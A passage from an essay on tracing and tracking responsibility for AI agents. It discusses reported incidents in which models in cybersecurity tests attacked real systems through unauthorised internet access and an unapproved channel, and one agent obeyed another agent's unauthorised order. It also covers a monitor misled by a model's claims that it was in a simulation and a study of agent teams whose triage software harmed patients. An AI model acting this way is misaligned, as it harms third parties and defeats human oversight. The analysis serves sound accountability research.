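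The models responded well to the narrow aim of solving the test, but not to the fact that the systems they entered belonged to people who had never agreed to take part. In September, Anthropic published a nearly direct test of tracking. Its researchers restarted models from various points in the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5 carried on when the researchers made it clearer that the targets were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was real but assumed that it was allowed to attack. It attacked significantly less often when clues suggested that nobody had authorised it.

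A third model had stopped by itself during the original incident after identifying its target as real. But it kept attacking in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time only by chance.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in this kind of test can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. This supports Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's view that people should judge control by looking at the whole system a model operates in, not just the model.

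As for tracing, different people at OpenAI had the knowledge and the authority. One team noticed in late May that an agent was communicating through an unapproved channel and that there had been forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know about the channel or its significance, and the tests resumed. This doesn't show whether the first team expected to answer for what happened next, but the division resembles the one between the engineers and the nurse in the triage case.

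OpenAI also had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company thinks the current version of that system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI has since clarified who must respond to a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In Baum and colleagues' terms, OpenAI has added a trigger for handing control back to a human and improved its inspection.

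In Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, the models' instructions said that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither the company nor the partner that built the tests knew this. They could have found out, since Anthropic identified three incidents within a day when it started looking in July. The earliest of these dated from April, and Anthropic missed a fourth, from January, in its first search. On a loose reading of the tracing condition, it is enough that someone could have understood the danger, while on the stricter reading, it depends on whether checking the connection was anybody's job.

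Several of the four failures happened at once. The instructions didn't state which systems the models could attack, which is a failure of specification. The models discounted evidence that their targets were real, which looks like a failure of compliance. For months, nobody found the incidents in the records. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so an unnoticed connection can't excuse those actions.

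There are now too many records for people to inspect themselves. When Anthropic searched about 481 million records, an automated filter picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. Software that reads another model's reasoning can also be misled by it. In an incident involving Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation. When researchers hid this reasoning from the monitor, it flagged about half. An inspector checking whether an agent respected its agenda should therefore look at its actions before reading its explanation.

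### Who accepted responsibility

NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reported that OpenAI had said its models were responsible for the attack. OpenAI (2026) had written that its models drove the incident, which is a claim about causes. Readers can easily mistake such a claim for one about responsibility, and a company might benefit if they did. But OpenAI had chosen the test and reduced the safeguards, and it later wrote that the incident should never have occurred.

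Anthropic wrote in July that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It linked this to "blameless" reviews, in which an organisation looks for causes without blaming individuals. This is quite close to strict moral answerability, since the company offers an explanation without first settling who was at fault. But in the same explanation the company also offered something like an excuse, saying that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that they were in a simulation.

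By September, Anthropic no longer accepted that excuse. It said it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on Claude's statements. It also admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misconduct this severe, and that leaving some alignment training out of Mythos 5 had been a mistake. This better explanation took almost two months of research, so an organisation that is responsible for an AI system should expect to have to explain its actions more than once.

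People also need to know that an incident happened before they can ask about it. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, but the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its July report had noticed nothing. Independent investigators can ask on behalf of others, if they get enough access. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, which excludes the warning signs in May. When a company sets the period under review, it also limits the questions that investigators can ask. Anthropic's agreement with METR allows wider access and runs for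 at least eight weeks.

Both companies have therefore accepted some responsibility as organisations, which fits List's view better than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's. They needn't publicly name a responsible individual. But OpenAI now says that AI systems must always stay under "meaningful human control", and the tracing condition requires someone inside the company to know that maintaining that control is their job.

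### A safety lead among AI agents

The agents in the Hugging Face incident formed a group that nobody had planned, but responsibility can also get lost in teams of agents that companies build on purpose. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less.

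The agents couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and even perfect software would have to treat 27 and discharge 73, at an average cost of $1,445. The researchers wanted to see how the agents would resolve the conflict. They compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, in which a manager gave each of eight programmers one part of the software.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's software caught sepsis cases at a rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The difference was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, and to fix the problem if they did notice. Each programmer kept to its own part, which is sensible for an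 individual agent but meant that none of them looked after the patients.

The researchers tried several remedies. The table shows each remedy's average gain over an ordinary team, and how much of that gain is statistically explained by the agents' testing, noticing and fixing.

| Arrangement | Gain in sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Share of gain explained |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 24 | 84% |
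| Team with a group chat | 13 | 74% |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 6% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 32 | 62% |

The manager made one of the eight programmers, the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed it to change any file. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety didn't close the gap, even though each could then fix problems in the others' work. Having the agents review one another didn't close it either. So the improvement seems to have come from giving the job to one particular agent, just as it helps to single out one person in human groups, where bystanders otherwise each assume that someone else will help.

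A safety lead alone worked better for some models than for others. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, only the combination of a lead and a document was fairly reliable, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the difference. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models and used another Claude model to judge the agents' actions. A higher safety score isn't always better, since software that treated everyone would catch every case but cost $4,000 a patient. The researchers therefore took the single agent's choice as their target, which assumes that choice was good.

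### Whether the lead is responsible

The safety lead was responsible in the forward-looking sense that it had a task and the authority to carry it out. That doesn't mean anyone could blame it for a missed case of sepsis, or that it could properly answer for one. A role adds duties to someone who is already a moral agent. A nurse who becomes a hospital's safety officer has more to answer for than before, because she could already understand why patients matter and accept or refuse the job. The researchers' instructions gave the lead new work, but they couldn't make it a moral agent if it wasn't one already.

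An agent doesn't need moral agency to produce these results. Most of the benefit came from more testing and from noticing and fixing more problems, which an agent can do without seeing itself as a fair target for blame. The lead made the team's work respond better to the danger to patients, which is good evidence about tracking. It doesn't help meet the tracing condition, which requires a human being.

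List could fairly reply that a future agent might meet his conditions for moral responsibility, and that a role would then matter to it as it does to a nurse. But the label wouldn't show that the agent met them, and in the meantime it could mislead the people in charge. Managers who hear that the software has a safety lead may check less themselves, and the diffusion of responsibility that the researchers removed from the team would then reappear among the humans.

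The Hugging Face incident shows another danger when AI agents take on different roles. One agent hesitated because it recognised that its next action was unauthorised. Another agent then told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this message as permission, although no human had given the second agent any authority. Agents may therefore defer to a leader even if nobody has legitimately appointed it. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

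A hospital that used a team of agents for triage should probably make one of them the safety lead and let it stop the queue. It should also choose a doctor who receives the lead's warnings, has time each week to inspect a sample of rankings, and can change the lead's agenda. If the lead never tested for unusual heart attacks because nobody had listed them, the hospital could give it better instructions, but the doctor would have to explain the omission.
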